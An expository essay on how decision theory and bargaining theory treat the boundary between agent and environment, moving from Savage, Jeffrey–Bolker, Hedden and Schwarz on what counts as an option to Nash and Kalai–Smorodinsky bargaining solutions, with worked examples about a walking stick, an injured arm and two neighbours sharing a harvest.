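# Agent–environment boundaries as a primitive in decision theory and bargaining

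## What does it mean to take the boundary between agent and environment as given?

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Game theory extends this to several agents whose choices affect one another. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, is the study of which agreement agents should reach when more than one would leave them all better off. In each case, somebody decides what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the world around it before the mathematics begins. This dividing line is the agent–environment boundary. It may follow a physical layer such as the skin, or exist only as a division of the variables in a model.

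The boundary between agent and environment can be unsettled, as an example from the physicist Niels Bohr shows. In a passage from *Atomic Theory and the Description of Nature* (1934), reprinted in Snyder's *On Whether People Have the Capacity to Make Observations of Mutually Exclusive Physical Phenomena*, Bohr asks the reader to recall feeling their way around a dark room with a stick. Someone who holds the stick loosely feels the stick itself, but with a firm grip they stop noticing it and feel whatever its far end touches. A change of grip alone seems to move the stick from the environment into the agent.

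Bohr was interested in measurement, where a physicist has to count some things as instrument and others as object. *Complementarity and Scientific Rationality* quotes him as calling where exactly observation comes in "a question of convenience". John von Neumann, who also helped to found the modern theory of utility, thought the boundary between observer and observed system was "arbitrary to a very large extent". In the passage, which appears in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021), he recalls counting a thermometer as part of the observer in one analysis and excluding even the observer's own eyes in another.

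A physicist can accept that freedom as long as the predictions are the same wherever the line falls, but a theorist of choice has no such assurance. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use Bohr's example of the stick to discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities in the description of the agent can change with the boundary.

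### The standard picture of a choice

The statistician Leonard Savage gave decision theory one of its classic forms in 1954. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes the theory's three ingredients. A state is one of the ways the world might be. An outcome is a result, described to include everything the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes. Savage's example was a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. The act of breaking it leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten.

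The agent attaches a probability p to each state and a utility u, a number measuring how much it values the result, to each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The rule is to choose an act for which this number is highest.

Suppose now that the person with the stick has to get down a dark staircase, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the stick is cracked. The person can either walk down leaning on the stick or leave it behind and climb down on hands and knees.

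| | Stick sound (0.9) | Stick cracked (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, leaning on the stick | quick descent, utility 10 | fall, utility 0 |
| Climb down on hands and knees | slow descent, utility 7 | slow descent, utility 7 |

Walking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Climbing has 7. So the person should walk.

In this table the stick belongs to the environment, and the columns show its condition. But a modeller could instead count the stick as part of the person, like an artificial leg. The stick's condition then determines what the agent can do. An agent with a sound stick has both options, and walking down brings 10. An agent with a cracked stick can only climb, so the best it can get is 7.

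Expected utility theory applies equally well to both versions, and its axioms don't determine which one to use. But if the person's stick is cracked, the first version leads to a fall and the second to a slow, safe climb. A modeller could fix this mismatch by letting the agent be unsure of its own abilities, but the axioms don't determine that choice either.

### Utility has no natural zero

The numbers 10, 7 and 0 need some justification, which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied in 1944. They listed axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. One axiom, for example, forbids circular preferences. They then proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which can be found from their preferences alone.

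To measure the utility of the slow descent, we assign 0 to the fall and 10 to the quick descent. We then offer the person a choice between a guaranteed slow descent and a lottery between the other two outcomes, and vary the odds until the person is indifferent. If this happens when the lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of the quick descent and a 30 per cent chance of the fall, the slow descent has utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

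The person's preferences determined the 7, but the measurer was free to choose any numbers in place of the 0 and the 10, as long as the better outcome got the larger one. A utility function is therefore unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, this change turns every expected utility EU into a × EU + b, so the order of the options stays the same.

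If a = 3 and b = −21, the quick descent now has utility 9, the slow one 0 and the fall −21. Walking has an expected utility of 6 and climbing 0, so walking is still preferred. But the zero has moved from the fall to the slow descent. Similarly, water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, though the temperature is the same. Buchak therefore doesn't count the zero point as a real fact about an agent's utilities.

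Utility has no natural zero, which is harmless when one person chooses alone. It matters more in bargaining, where we want to describe what each side gains from a deal and so need a starting point to measure from. The usual one is the disagreement point, the pair of utilities that the two parties receive if talks fail. The axioms of utility do not supply this point.

### Games, independence and causal graphs

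In a two-player game, each player has a list of strategies, and each pair of strategies gives each player a utility. The other player's strategy plays part of the role that the state of the world had in the staircase table. The boundary now separates the players from each other as well as from their environment. If two people are at the top of the stairs with only one stick, for example, the modeller has to decide whose list includes "walk, leaning on the stick".

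Some attempts to define boundaries rely on conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are independent given a third, Z, if someone who knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). For example, when someone drags a stick across a floor, the roughness of the floor is correlated with the buzzing in their palm. But if we already know exactly how the stick is shaking, knowing the roughness doesn't help us predict the buzzing, assuming the floor affects the palm only through that shaking.

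A causal graph draws these relations with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The example becomes floor → stick → palm, and the independence follows from the missing arrow between floor and palm. *Discovering Agents*, a paper on recognising agents in causal models, describes a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares on an icy floor and chooses to go left or right. The choice and the ice determine where the mouse ends up, and its final position and the cheese's location determine whether it eats. Anyone who draws this graph has already decided that the ice is part of the mouse's environment.

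### Four statuses of a boundary

In both versions of the staircase problem, the boundary is a *fixed given*. The modeller puts the stick on one side of it before applying the theory. Savage's vocabulary of acts, states and outcomes has no term for the boundary. A critic may find the modeller's choice silly, but cannot say it violates any axiom.

Axiomatic theories treat their basic terms differently. Geometers leave "point" and "line" undefined and fix their behaviour through axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did the same with preference. A boundary would be a *primitive* if it were likewise an undefined term that can take different values and that the axioms constrain. The theory might contain a symbol B, with the value "ends at the hand" or "ends at the tip of the stick", and axioms would limit how options and utilities may change when B changes. One possible axiom requires the best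 choice to be the same for either value of B. The two treatments of the cracked stick violate it, since the person walks in one and climbs in the other. The axiom may be a bad one, but a theorist who takes the boundary as given cannot state it, and so cannot ask whether it is.

Constraining the boundary with axioms is as important as letting it vary. If the modeller could set the symbol B at will, with no axiom attached, B would be little more than a fixed given with a name.

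A *derived boundary* follows from a definition instead of being stipulated directly. If a theorist defines the agent as everything that moves in step with the hand, then a firmly held stick is part of the agent, but a loosely held one is part of the environment because it swings about with whatever it hits. Abel and colleagues mention two formal devices that could define such a boundary. One is a cut in a graph, which splits the nodes into two groups. The other is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The modeller still has some discretion, because somebody has to pick the variables and the definition.

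The last possibility is that the agents *choose* the boundary. The person on the stairs can tighten or loosen their grip on purpose, and two people can agree on which of them gets the stick. States similarly change their borders by treaty or war. The boundary is then part of what an option brings about, and an agent can have preferences about it. But the model must already give the person a boundary before they can decide to tighten their grip and make the stick part of them. A theorist who lets agents choose their boundaries therefore still has to say where the first boundary came from, and that boundary must have one of the other three statuses.

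A boundary can be both derived and chosen if a theorist defines it by patterns of movement and also lets the person change those patterns. But it cannot be both derived and primitive within one theory, because deriving it means defining it, and a primitive is left undefined.

This classification also differs from an older one in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* distinguishes bona fide boundaries, which rest on a physical discontinuity or a difference in quality, from fiat boundaries, which people draw. That distinction is between kinds of boundary in the world, whereas the four statuses describe the job a boundary does in a theory. Skin may be a bona fide boundary and still enter a decision table as a fixed given, while a fiat boundary, such as a border drawn with a ruler, could be the value of a primitive.

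### The claim of July 2022

The question in its present form comes from *«Boundaries», Part 1*, a post of 26 July 2022 in which the mathematician Andrew Critch claimed that boundaries are "a missing concept from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory". The series went on to discuss AI alignment and existential risk, but this claim is about games and bargains in general.

Critch used "boundary" to mean a layer of some kind that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls, the separation of social groups and national borders, so the term covers much more than physical membranes. He did not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary, and he required that a boundary not be purely a matter of the living system's own judgement. Several of his examples, most clearly national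 borders, are still fiat boundaries by the encyclopedia's standard. This is consistent with his requirement, because a border can rest on convention without being up to any one party.

Critch's claim has two parts. The first is that the axioms contain no term for the boundary, which is easy to check against Savage's acts, states and outcomes. The second is that the theory would be better with such a term, which needs an argument. He argued that boundaries could supply the disagreement point that bargaining theorists otherwise have to assume. He described his account of the missing disagreement point as an uncontroversial overview of established research, but labelled his proposal to fill the gap with boundaries "research ideas", so readers should treat the proposal as more tentative.

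Critch had also remarked that most formal descriptions of living rational agents leave out the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. He excepted a few isolated pockets of work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that this overlooked a large academic literature. He said that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes organisms in terms of Markov blankets, and his school had published dozens or hundreds of papers on the importance of boundaries for living systems. Researchers on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself, had done the same. Kulveit granted that this way of thinking is less common among people attached to the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework, in which he included most of economics and game theory.

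Critch agreed about the references, especially Friston's, but replied that this understanding had not adequately reached the fields that rely on utility. He said his post was about concepts missing from those fields, not concepts nobody had ever thought of.

Kulveit was right about the history, and Critch's opening remark was too sweeping. The narrower claim holds, because a concept can be familiar to biologists and still have no place in the axioms of bargaining. An economist could use a Markov blanket, which is a derived boundary, to say where an agent ends, but would also need axioms connecting that boundary to the agent's options and to what the agent gets if talks fail.

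## Where do theories of individual choice draw the line between agent and world?

An axiom that ties boundaries to options needs an account of what an option is, and decision theorists have rarely given one. *Boundaries* aside, people who write about choosing and acting usually start from a well-defined set of options without asking where it came from, as *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes. The two best-known formal theories of individual choice draw the line between agent and world very differently, but both leave the list of options to the modeller.

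### Savage keeps acts and states apart

Savage's states describe whatever matters to the result and lies outside the agent's control. If f(s) is the outcome to which act f leads in state s, the expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states.

In Savage's theory, the agent's probability function P assigns probabilities only to states and sets of states. "The stick is cracked" has a probability, but "I will walk down leaning on the stick" does not, because it describes an act. Each state s also has the same probability P(s) whichever act the agent is evaluating. If leaning on the stick can crack it, the modeller can't use "the stick cracks" as a state, because its probability would depend on the act. They need a state the agent can't influence, such as "the stick is too weak to bear a person's weight". The modeller therefore has to separate what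 the agent controls from what it doesn't before calculating anything.

Savage's proof resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it uses acts in place of lotteries and derives both the utilities and a single probability function P from the agent's preferences. For example, one act on the staircase leads to a quick descent if the stick is sound and a fall if it is cracked, and a second act has these outcomes reversed. Someone who wants to avoid falling and prefers the first act must think the stick is more likely to be sound than cracked.

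No way of walking downstairs makes a cracked stick hold and a sound one give way. Savage still needs the person to rank an act that would do this, because his proof requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, a requirement called the rectangular field assumption. With two states (the stick is cracked or sound) and three outcomes (quick descent, slow descent and fall), there are 3² = 9 functions, and the person on the stairs can choose only two of them. An act in Savage's sense is therefore not necessarily an option. The states and outcomes determine the nine functions, but somebody has to specify which two are available.

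### Jeffrey and Bolker put everything in one space

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that has no such separation. They replaced acts, states and outcomes with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. "The stick is cracked", "I walk down leaning on the stick" and "I fall" are all propositions, and the agent can join them with "and", "or" and "not". Jeffrey's reason, quoted by Schwarz (2020) in *Objects of Choice*, was that "the human agent is taken to be part of nature", which makes the agent's actions events in the world like any others.

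The expected utility of an act A is now

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u(A and s).

Here P(s | A) is the probability of state s given that the agent does A. It replaces Savage's P(s), so the modeller may use "the stick cracks" as a state even if leaning on the stick makes cracking more likely. Causal decision theorists, who want to count only what the act would bring about, replace P(s | A) with the probability of s on the supposition that the agent were to do A, but they can still treat acts as propositions.

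Some defenders of Jeffrey and Bolker's theory argue for it from subjective naturalism, which treats an agent as a physical system like any other. They draw two requirements from this view. *Richness* means that a model of the agent must include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. *Austerity* means that the model must leave out events the agent thinks impossible. Savage's theory violates richness because his agents have no probabilities for their own acts, and it violates austerity because they have to rank acts like the impossible one on the staircase. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory satisfies both, since "I lean on the stick" is a proposition like any other and the agent can drop whatever it is certain won't happen. The defenders see this as a useful start on a theory of embedded agents, but don't claim it is complete.

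Doing without Savage's impossible acts has a drawback, though, because they helped to pin down a single probability function. Bolker's theorem determines probabilities only up to a certain kind of transformation, so different probability functions can fit the same preferences. The argument from richness is also open to challenge, because some philosophers deny that agents should have probabilities for their own acts while deciding between them.

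Even if both requirements are right, they don't specify what the options are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that we can calculate an expected utility for any proposition. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to bring this about now, because nobody can. A theorist therefore has to choose a narrower set of propositions as the options, and the rules for combining propositions don't determine which ones. Jeffrey and Bolker removed the boundary between agent and world from the formula, so the modeller has to restore it by listing the options.

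### An arm that works nine times in ten

The choice of list can change what the agent should do. Suppose a person with an injured arm can win a prize worth 100 by pressing a button. The arm moves as intended with probability 0.9. If it fails, the person knocks over something valuable, an outcome worth −200. They can also walk away with a smaller prize worth 80.

| Option on the list | Expected utility | Walking away | Recommendation |
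|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button | 1 × 100 + 0 × (−200) = 100 | 80 | Press |
| Trying to press the button | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70 | 80 | Walk away |

If pressing is the option, the formula uses the probability of each result given that the person presses the button. Failing to press it then has probability zero, so the −200 gets zero weight. Hedden makes this point about acts in general. Switching to causal decision theory doesn't help, because supposing that the person presses the button also rules out their failing to press it.

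The two rows differ in where the agent ends. In the row for pressing, the arm is part of the agent, and the modeller assumes that it works. In the row for trying, the arm is part of the environment, and its condition is uncertain, like the stick's.

Walking away is clearly the sensible choice here, so pressing should not be on the list. If p is the probability that the arm obeys, trying is worth 100p − 200(1 − p), which exceeds 80 when p is above 14/15, or about 0.933. With an arm more reliable than that, both lists lead to the same choice, and the mistake would be easy to miss. Most people's arms are that reliable, which may be one reason decision theorists can usually write "press the button" in a table and still reach the right choice.

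### Hedden moves the boundary inwards

Hedden gives a counterexample to the obvious view that a person's options are the acts they are able to perform. A hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek, mid-thigh deep. She is able to ford it, and would get the most out of doing so, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for turning back.

According to Schwarz, Hedden wrongly attributed the obvious view to Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis himself defined options in 1981 as the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will. This definition has a different problem, which Schwarz illustrates in *What are our options?*. Someone who can raise their hand at will can, by doing so, also make it true that they raise their hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This proposition is more specific than "I raise my hand", so Lewis's definition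 includes a fact about ancient Rome in the option and fails to separate what the agent contributes from what was already the case.

Hedden wants a theory of options that can guide people, support criticism of their choices and predict what rational people will do. He argues that a person must be able to carry out each of their options and must believe that they can. He also requires that any two people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Suppose Jane has a double, Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to cross her own creek. If Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to turn back, neither can know which advice applies to her.

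Hedden proposes that a person's options are the decisions they can make. Jane can decide to ford the creek, but whether she then gets across depends on her legs and the water. Hedden relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a person can make any decision they don't believe would be ineffective, so which decisions someone can make depends only on their beliefs. If options were instead whatever people believe they can do, they could include things people can't do, because beliefs may be wrong. If options were whatever people know they can do, Jane's and Twin Jane's would again differ, because both are confident of getting across but only Jane knows that she can. In the button problem, the option is deciding to press, the arm belongs to the environment, and the person walks away.

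But a person can also be prevented from making a decision. Suppose a demon watches Jane's brain and will strike her down if she is about to decide to ford the creek. Her beliefs and desires are the same as before, but she can no longer make that decision. *Options must be external* (2020) uses cases like this, named after Harry Frankfurt, to argue that Hedden's requirements leave nobody with any options. For any decision a person could make, there could be someone with the same beliefs and desires whom a demon would stop from making it. The decision isn't an option for that second person, and Hedden gives the same options to everyone with the same beliefs and desires, so it isn't an option for the first person either. The paper proposes letting options depend partly on facts outside the mind.

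This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find a boundary by moving inwards until nothing can go wrong. Hedden responded that decision theory doesn't apply to people with demons. That protects the theory, but it means that whether a decision is an option depends partly on facts outside the agent's beliefs and desires.

### Schwarz makes options primitive

Schwarz has further objections to treating options as decisions with a describable content. People can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it, so they have no special certainty about their decisions. Descriptions of decisions are also too coarse. Jeffrey had imagined an experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quirks of his rifle, in effect choosing between thousands of ways of tensing his joints. "He decides to hit the target" covers far too many of these, and although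 "he decides to tense his joints in exactly this way" picks out just one, the marksman would not recognise that description. Schwarz imagines a prize for deciding on one exact combination of tensions. If that decision were among the marksman's options under that description, he would be irrational not to win the prize, which is absurd.

Jeffrey also proposed treating an option as a gamble. The person with the injured arm chooses a 0.9 chance of pressing the button and a 0.1 chance of failing, which gives the right answer, 70. Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this idea, but asks how the agent knows that the gamble is on offer. A robot trying to move left might have a 0.8 chance of moving and a 0.2 chance of staying put, until it learns that the floor is slippery and the chances change. Its programmers can't fix these numbers in advance, so the robot has to work them out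 from what it has learned about its motor commands.

Schwarz's proposal begins with an agent's commands, or *control states*, the internal states through which its beliefs and desires govern its behaviour. In a simple robot, a control state might be an electrical signal to the motors. For each control state X, Schwarz adds a new element X* to the things the agent assigns probabilities to. X* tags X but doesn't describe it, and no ordinary proposition about the world entails X* or follows from it. When the agent chooses X* after deliberating, it becomes certain of X*, and a reliable mechanism produces X.

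The agent learns from experience what tends to follow each tag. Let T* be the tag for the control state that normally makes the injured person press the button. The injured person has found that P(press | T*) = 0.9, so T* is worth 70 and they walk away. Suppose physiotherapy raises the probability to 0.95. T* is now worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−200) = 85, and they should choose it. Only their beliefs about what follows from each option have changed, not the options themselves.

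Schwarz suggests that the tags could also help to explain where Savage's acts come from, a question that economists have largely ignored. If the person is certain what T* would lead to when the arm works and when it doesn't, then T* determines a function from states to outcomes, which is what Savage calls an act. Schwarz admits that the tags can't replace Savage's acts in economics. The control state for saying "yes" might get someone a piece of cake on one occasion and a saucer of mud on another, so nobody has stable preferences between saying "yes" and saying "no".

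Schwarz's option propositions come closest in this literature to a primitive boundary. He does not define them in the agent's ordinary vocabulary, but he requires that no option entail another and that whatever the agent can make true come about through the choice of some option. The agent must also be able to produce the control state behind each option, and Schwarz ensures this by setting aside the cases with demons.

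In Schwarz's account, however, the option is primitive, not the boundary. The tags correspond one to one with the control states, and Schwarz says that a complete model would have to specify which control states are available. The boundary lies wherever those states are. Because he identifies them by their role in governing behaviour, the boundary is derived, even though the tags are primitive.

The job description also leaves some choice about where to put the boundary. Moving a limb seems to involve a hierarchy of control systems. Schwarz gives what he calls the "lazy response" and treats the hierarchy as a mechanism for selecting a final motor command. But suppose that the injured person's signals leave the brain perfectly but reach the elbow only nine times in ten. Choosing the control state is worth 70 if it is in the brain and 100 if it is in the nerve below the elbow. Schwarz could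 reply that the link between a tag and its control state has to be reliable, which rules out the elbow. That restriction is sensible, but reliability comes in degrees, and none of his conditions governs how the value of an option may change when the theorist moves the control state.

He may not need such a condition. On his account, a person who tightens their grip on Bohr's stick makes the tip more likely to go where they want, but doesn't extend the agent to the tip. A theorist can therefore keep the boundary fixed deep inside the agent and use probabilities to describe how reliably the agent controls everything further out. For a person choosing alone, this is a real alternative to a moving boundary, and anyone who wants the boundary to vary has to explain what a fixed one misses.

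### Can people assign probabilities to their own acts?

Jeffrey's formula uses P(s | A), which textbooks define as P(s and A) divided by P(A). If the agent has no probability for A, the ratio is undefined. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think people should not assign probabilities to the acts they are deciding between. If they are right, richness is a mistake, and Savage had good reason to keep acts out of P.

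Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines their arguments, some of which treat probabilities as betting rates. On this view, someone who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay up to 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it happens. Spohn argues that this doesn't work for bets on one's own acts. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with an agent who will switch from act B to act A for any gain above 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and returns 15 brings a gain of 5, so the agent should take it and do A. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 has the same ratio of cost to return but a gain of only 2, so the agent should refuse it. Since the agent's choice depends on the size of the gain, no ratio can serve as its betting rate for A.

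Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that these probabilities would make the theory of choice pointless, a result he calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". Suppose someone offers the person with the injured arm a bet that returns 10 if they walk away. They prefer to walk away and can do so at will, so they should pay any price up to 10 for the bet, which makes their betting rate 1. If the betting rate is a probability, they are certain that they will walk away. But Levi holds that an act is no longer an option for someone who is certain that they will not do it. Trying to press the button is therefore no longer an option, and the rule to maximise expected utility has nothing left to rule out.

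Rabinowicz objects that the person is willing to take the bet only in combination with walking away. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi replies that his agent controls the whole combination, so there is no such doubt.

Rabinowicz concedes that people have no betting rates for the acts they are deciding between. He concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, since the offer of a bet can change how likely someone is to act. Levi grants that people could have probabilities for their options, as long as they don't use them to calculate expected utilities, but he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether these probabilities are useful. Rabinowicz thinks they are, because someone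 who is very unlikely to choose an option can spend less time thinking about it. Also, in some problems, leaning towards an act is evidence that it will turn out badly, so a person needs to keep track of how likely they are to do it.

Hájek (2016) gives the better reply to Levi in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. People who are certain that they will choose rationally may still have to work out which choice is rational, and until they do, they can't rule out any option. An ideal reasoner who sees the answer at once is never uncertain in this way, but doesn't need to deliberate either.

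A theorist could ban these probabilities and still use Jeffrey's formula. Rabinowicz points out that P(s | A) could exist without P(A), although Jeffrey's original theory implies that agents have both. The greater difficulty is that the ban also rules out probabilities for other events. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he is certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The probability that she worries must then equal the probability that he goes there, so he can't have one without the other. Spohn and Levi accept that their thesis extends to events that depend probabilistically on the agent's options.

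If the thesis were true, a theorist could use it to derive a boundary by defining the agent's side as exactly those propositions to which the agent can't assign a probability while deliberating. But this would put the wife's worry on the husband's side. The theorist could move it back by pointing out that she worries because of his choice, but would then be drawing the boundary by causation rather than by missing probabilities.

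## What do utilities leave undecided in bargaining?

A person choosing alone can treat everything beyond their own commands as an uncertain environment and assign probabilities to it. This is harder when that environment includes another person who is also choosing. Even if the two know each other's utilities exactly, those utilities may be consistent with many outcomes.

Suppose two neighbours can harvest 10 units of food a day by working together, but have to agree on how to share it. Without an agreement, each gets only 2 units from their own garden. For both of them, each extra unit of food adds one unit of utility. Both would accept any split that gives them more than 2. Each would like to get 8, and their utilities don't determine who has to concede.

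### Too many equilibria

Game theorists usually predict an outcome by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Many games have a huge number of these equilibria, as results known as folk theorems show.

Some folk theorems cover games that the same players repeat forever. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the example, nobody can force a neighbour below 2, because that neighbour can always stay at home.

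Suppose the neighbours settle on 3 units for the first and 7 for the second every day. Either could cheat by running off with the whole harvest, but after any cheating both stay at home for ever. Let each day count δ times as much as the day before, where δ is between 0 and 1. The first neighbour can have 3 a day for ever, or 10 today and 2 a day from then on, which is worth a weighted daily average of

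10(1 − δ) + 2δ = 10 − 8δ.

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 10 − 8δ, which means δ ≥ 7/8. The second neighbour gets 7, so has less reason to cheat. If δ is 0.9, the same threat supports every split in which both get at least 2.8 units, and as δ approaches 1 this minimum falls towards 2.

Players who can make binding commitments don't need repetition. Each neighbour could sign a contract to accept the 3–7 split if the other has signed the same contract, and to stay at home otherwise. Neither can gain by signing something else, since the alternative is 2 units. But contracts of the same form for 5–5 or 7–3 would be equally stable. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, cite folk theorems of this kind to explain why a theorist can't just treat contract signing as another game and solve it, because that game has many equilibria and someone still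 has to select one. Critch similarly concludes that both groups of theorems give little help in predicting what will happen in a real interaction or deciding what should.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Bargaining theorists describe a bargaining problem by a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. S contains every pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that the parties can reach by agreement, including agreements to toss a coin between two deals. For the neighbours, S contains all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 10, and d is (2, 2). A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point of S for every such problem.

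The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed conditions that a rule should meet. In the modern form that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them, there are four:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other feasible point is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
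- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility doesn't change the physical outcome.
- *Contraction independence*: if some deals become unavailable, but the chosen one is still available and d is unchanged, the choice stays the same.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Among the points that leave neither party worse off than at d, it picks the one where the product of their gains,

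(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

is largest. His proof begins by rescaling the utilities so that this point gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would offer a larger product. S therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality pick (1, 1) from the larger set, and by contraction independence it must also be the choice from S.

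The neighbours share all 10 units, so u₂ = 10 − u₁, and the product is largest when

u₁ = (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

With d = (2, 2), each gets 5. The product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 2 × 4 = 8 for a 4–6 split. Each neighbour receives what they would have had without a deal, plus half of what is left over. An extra unit in the first neighbour's garden therefore gets them an extra half unit in the agreement.

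Nash set the utility of no cooperation at zero for both parties, which supplied the zero point that utility otherwise lacks, but he took as given what would happen without cooperation. He also considered only cases where neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent, so his analysis covers the neighbours only if neither can harm the other's garden without permission.

### The disputed axiom

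Economists have argued most about contraction independence. Suppose the second neighbour can't use more than 6 units of food. The 5–5 split is still available, so Nash's rule still selects it. But the second neighbour's best possible deal is now worse, so one might expect their claim to be weaker.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes this into account. Each party receives the same fraction of the most they could gain without leaving the other worse off than at d, and this fraction is as high as possible. With the limit of 6, the first neighbour could gain up to 6 units (from 2 to 8) and the second up to 4 (from 2 to 6). Together they can gain only 6 of these 10 units, so each gets 60 per cent of their maximum gain, and the split is 5.6 to 4.4.

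The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps Nash's first three axioms but replaces contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom says that if S expands without changing the most that one party could gain, the other party must not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate it. Suppose the neighbours can choose between deals with gains of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4.5, 4.5), and lotteries over them. Nash's rule picks (4.5, 4.5). They then discover a deal with gains of (6, 4.2). Nash's rule switches to it, because 6 × 4.2 is more than 4.5 × 4.5. The second neighbour's gain falls from 4.5 to 4.2, even though the most the first could gain is still 6. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they agree on a lottery that gives each a gain of about 4.6.

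Utilities don't determine which axiom is right. But the two rules agree for every disagreement point when the neighbours divide 10 units and neither has a limit. Even with the limit, switching rules moves only 0.6 units from one neighbour to the other. Changing the disagreement point d from (2, 2) to (4, 0) moves 2 units under Nash's rule, and neither rule determines what d should be.

Both rules also depend only on S and d, which Kıbrıs reports as a common criticism. The neighbours might each have 2 units without a deal because strong fences protect their gardens or because it has never occurred to them to steal, and the solution is the same in both cases. The economist John Roemer objected in the 1980s that this leaves out the economic environment, such as which goods the parties are dividing. In *Bargaining with Intertemporal Maximin Payoffs*, Martinet, Gajardo and De Lara (2019) respond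 by starting from the available alternatives, including a disagreement alternative, and calculating S and d from them. For a household choosing a new flat, the disagreement alternative might be staying in the current one. This makes the origin of the disagreement point explicit, but the modeller still has to specify the disagreement alternative.

### Nash lets the parties choose their threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Suppose either neighbour can now raid the other's garden instead of staying at home. The first neighbour is the better raider and would take both of the second's units, while the second would take only one of the first's. If they both raid, they also trample the gardens, and each loses another unit.

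| | Second stays home | Second raids |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays home** | without a deal (2, 2); agreed split 5–5 | without a deal (1, 3); agreed split 4–6 |
| **First raids** | without a deal (4, 0); agreed split 7–3 | without a deal (2, 0); agreed split 6–4 |

In Nash's model, each neighbour first commits to what they will do if talks fail, and the two commitments together determine the disagreement point d. They then divide the harvest by his 1950 solution. Since both can work out in advance how their threats will affect the split, each chooses a threat to improve their own share.

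The first neighbour's share is (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so the first neighbour wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and the second wants it as small as possible. If the second threatens to stay at home, the first gets 7 by threatening a raid and 5 otherwise. If the second threatens a raid, the first gets 6 by doing the same and 4 otherwise. The first should therefore threaten a raid in either case. The second should too, since it brings them 6 instead of 5 if the first threatens to stay at home, and 4 instead of 3 if the first threatens a raid. So d = (2, 0), and the neighbours agree on 6 units for the first and 4 for the second, without either carrying out a raid.

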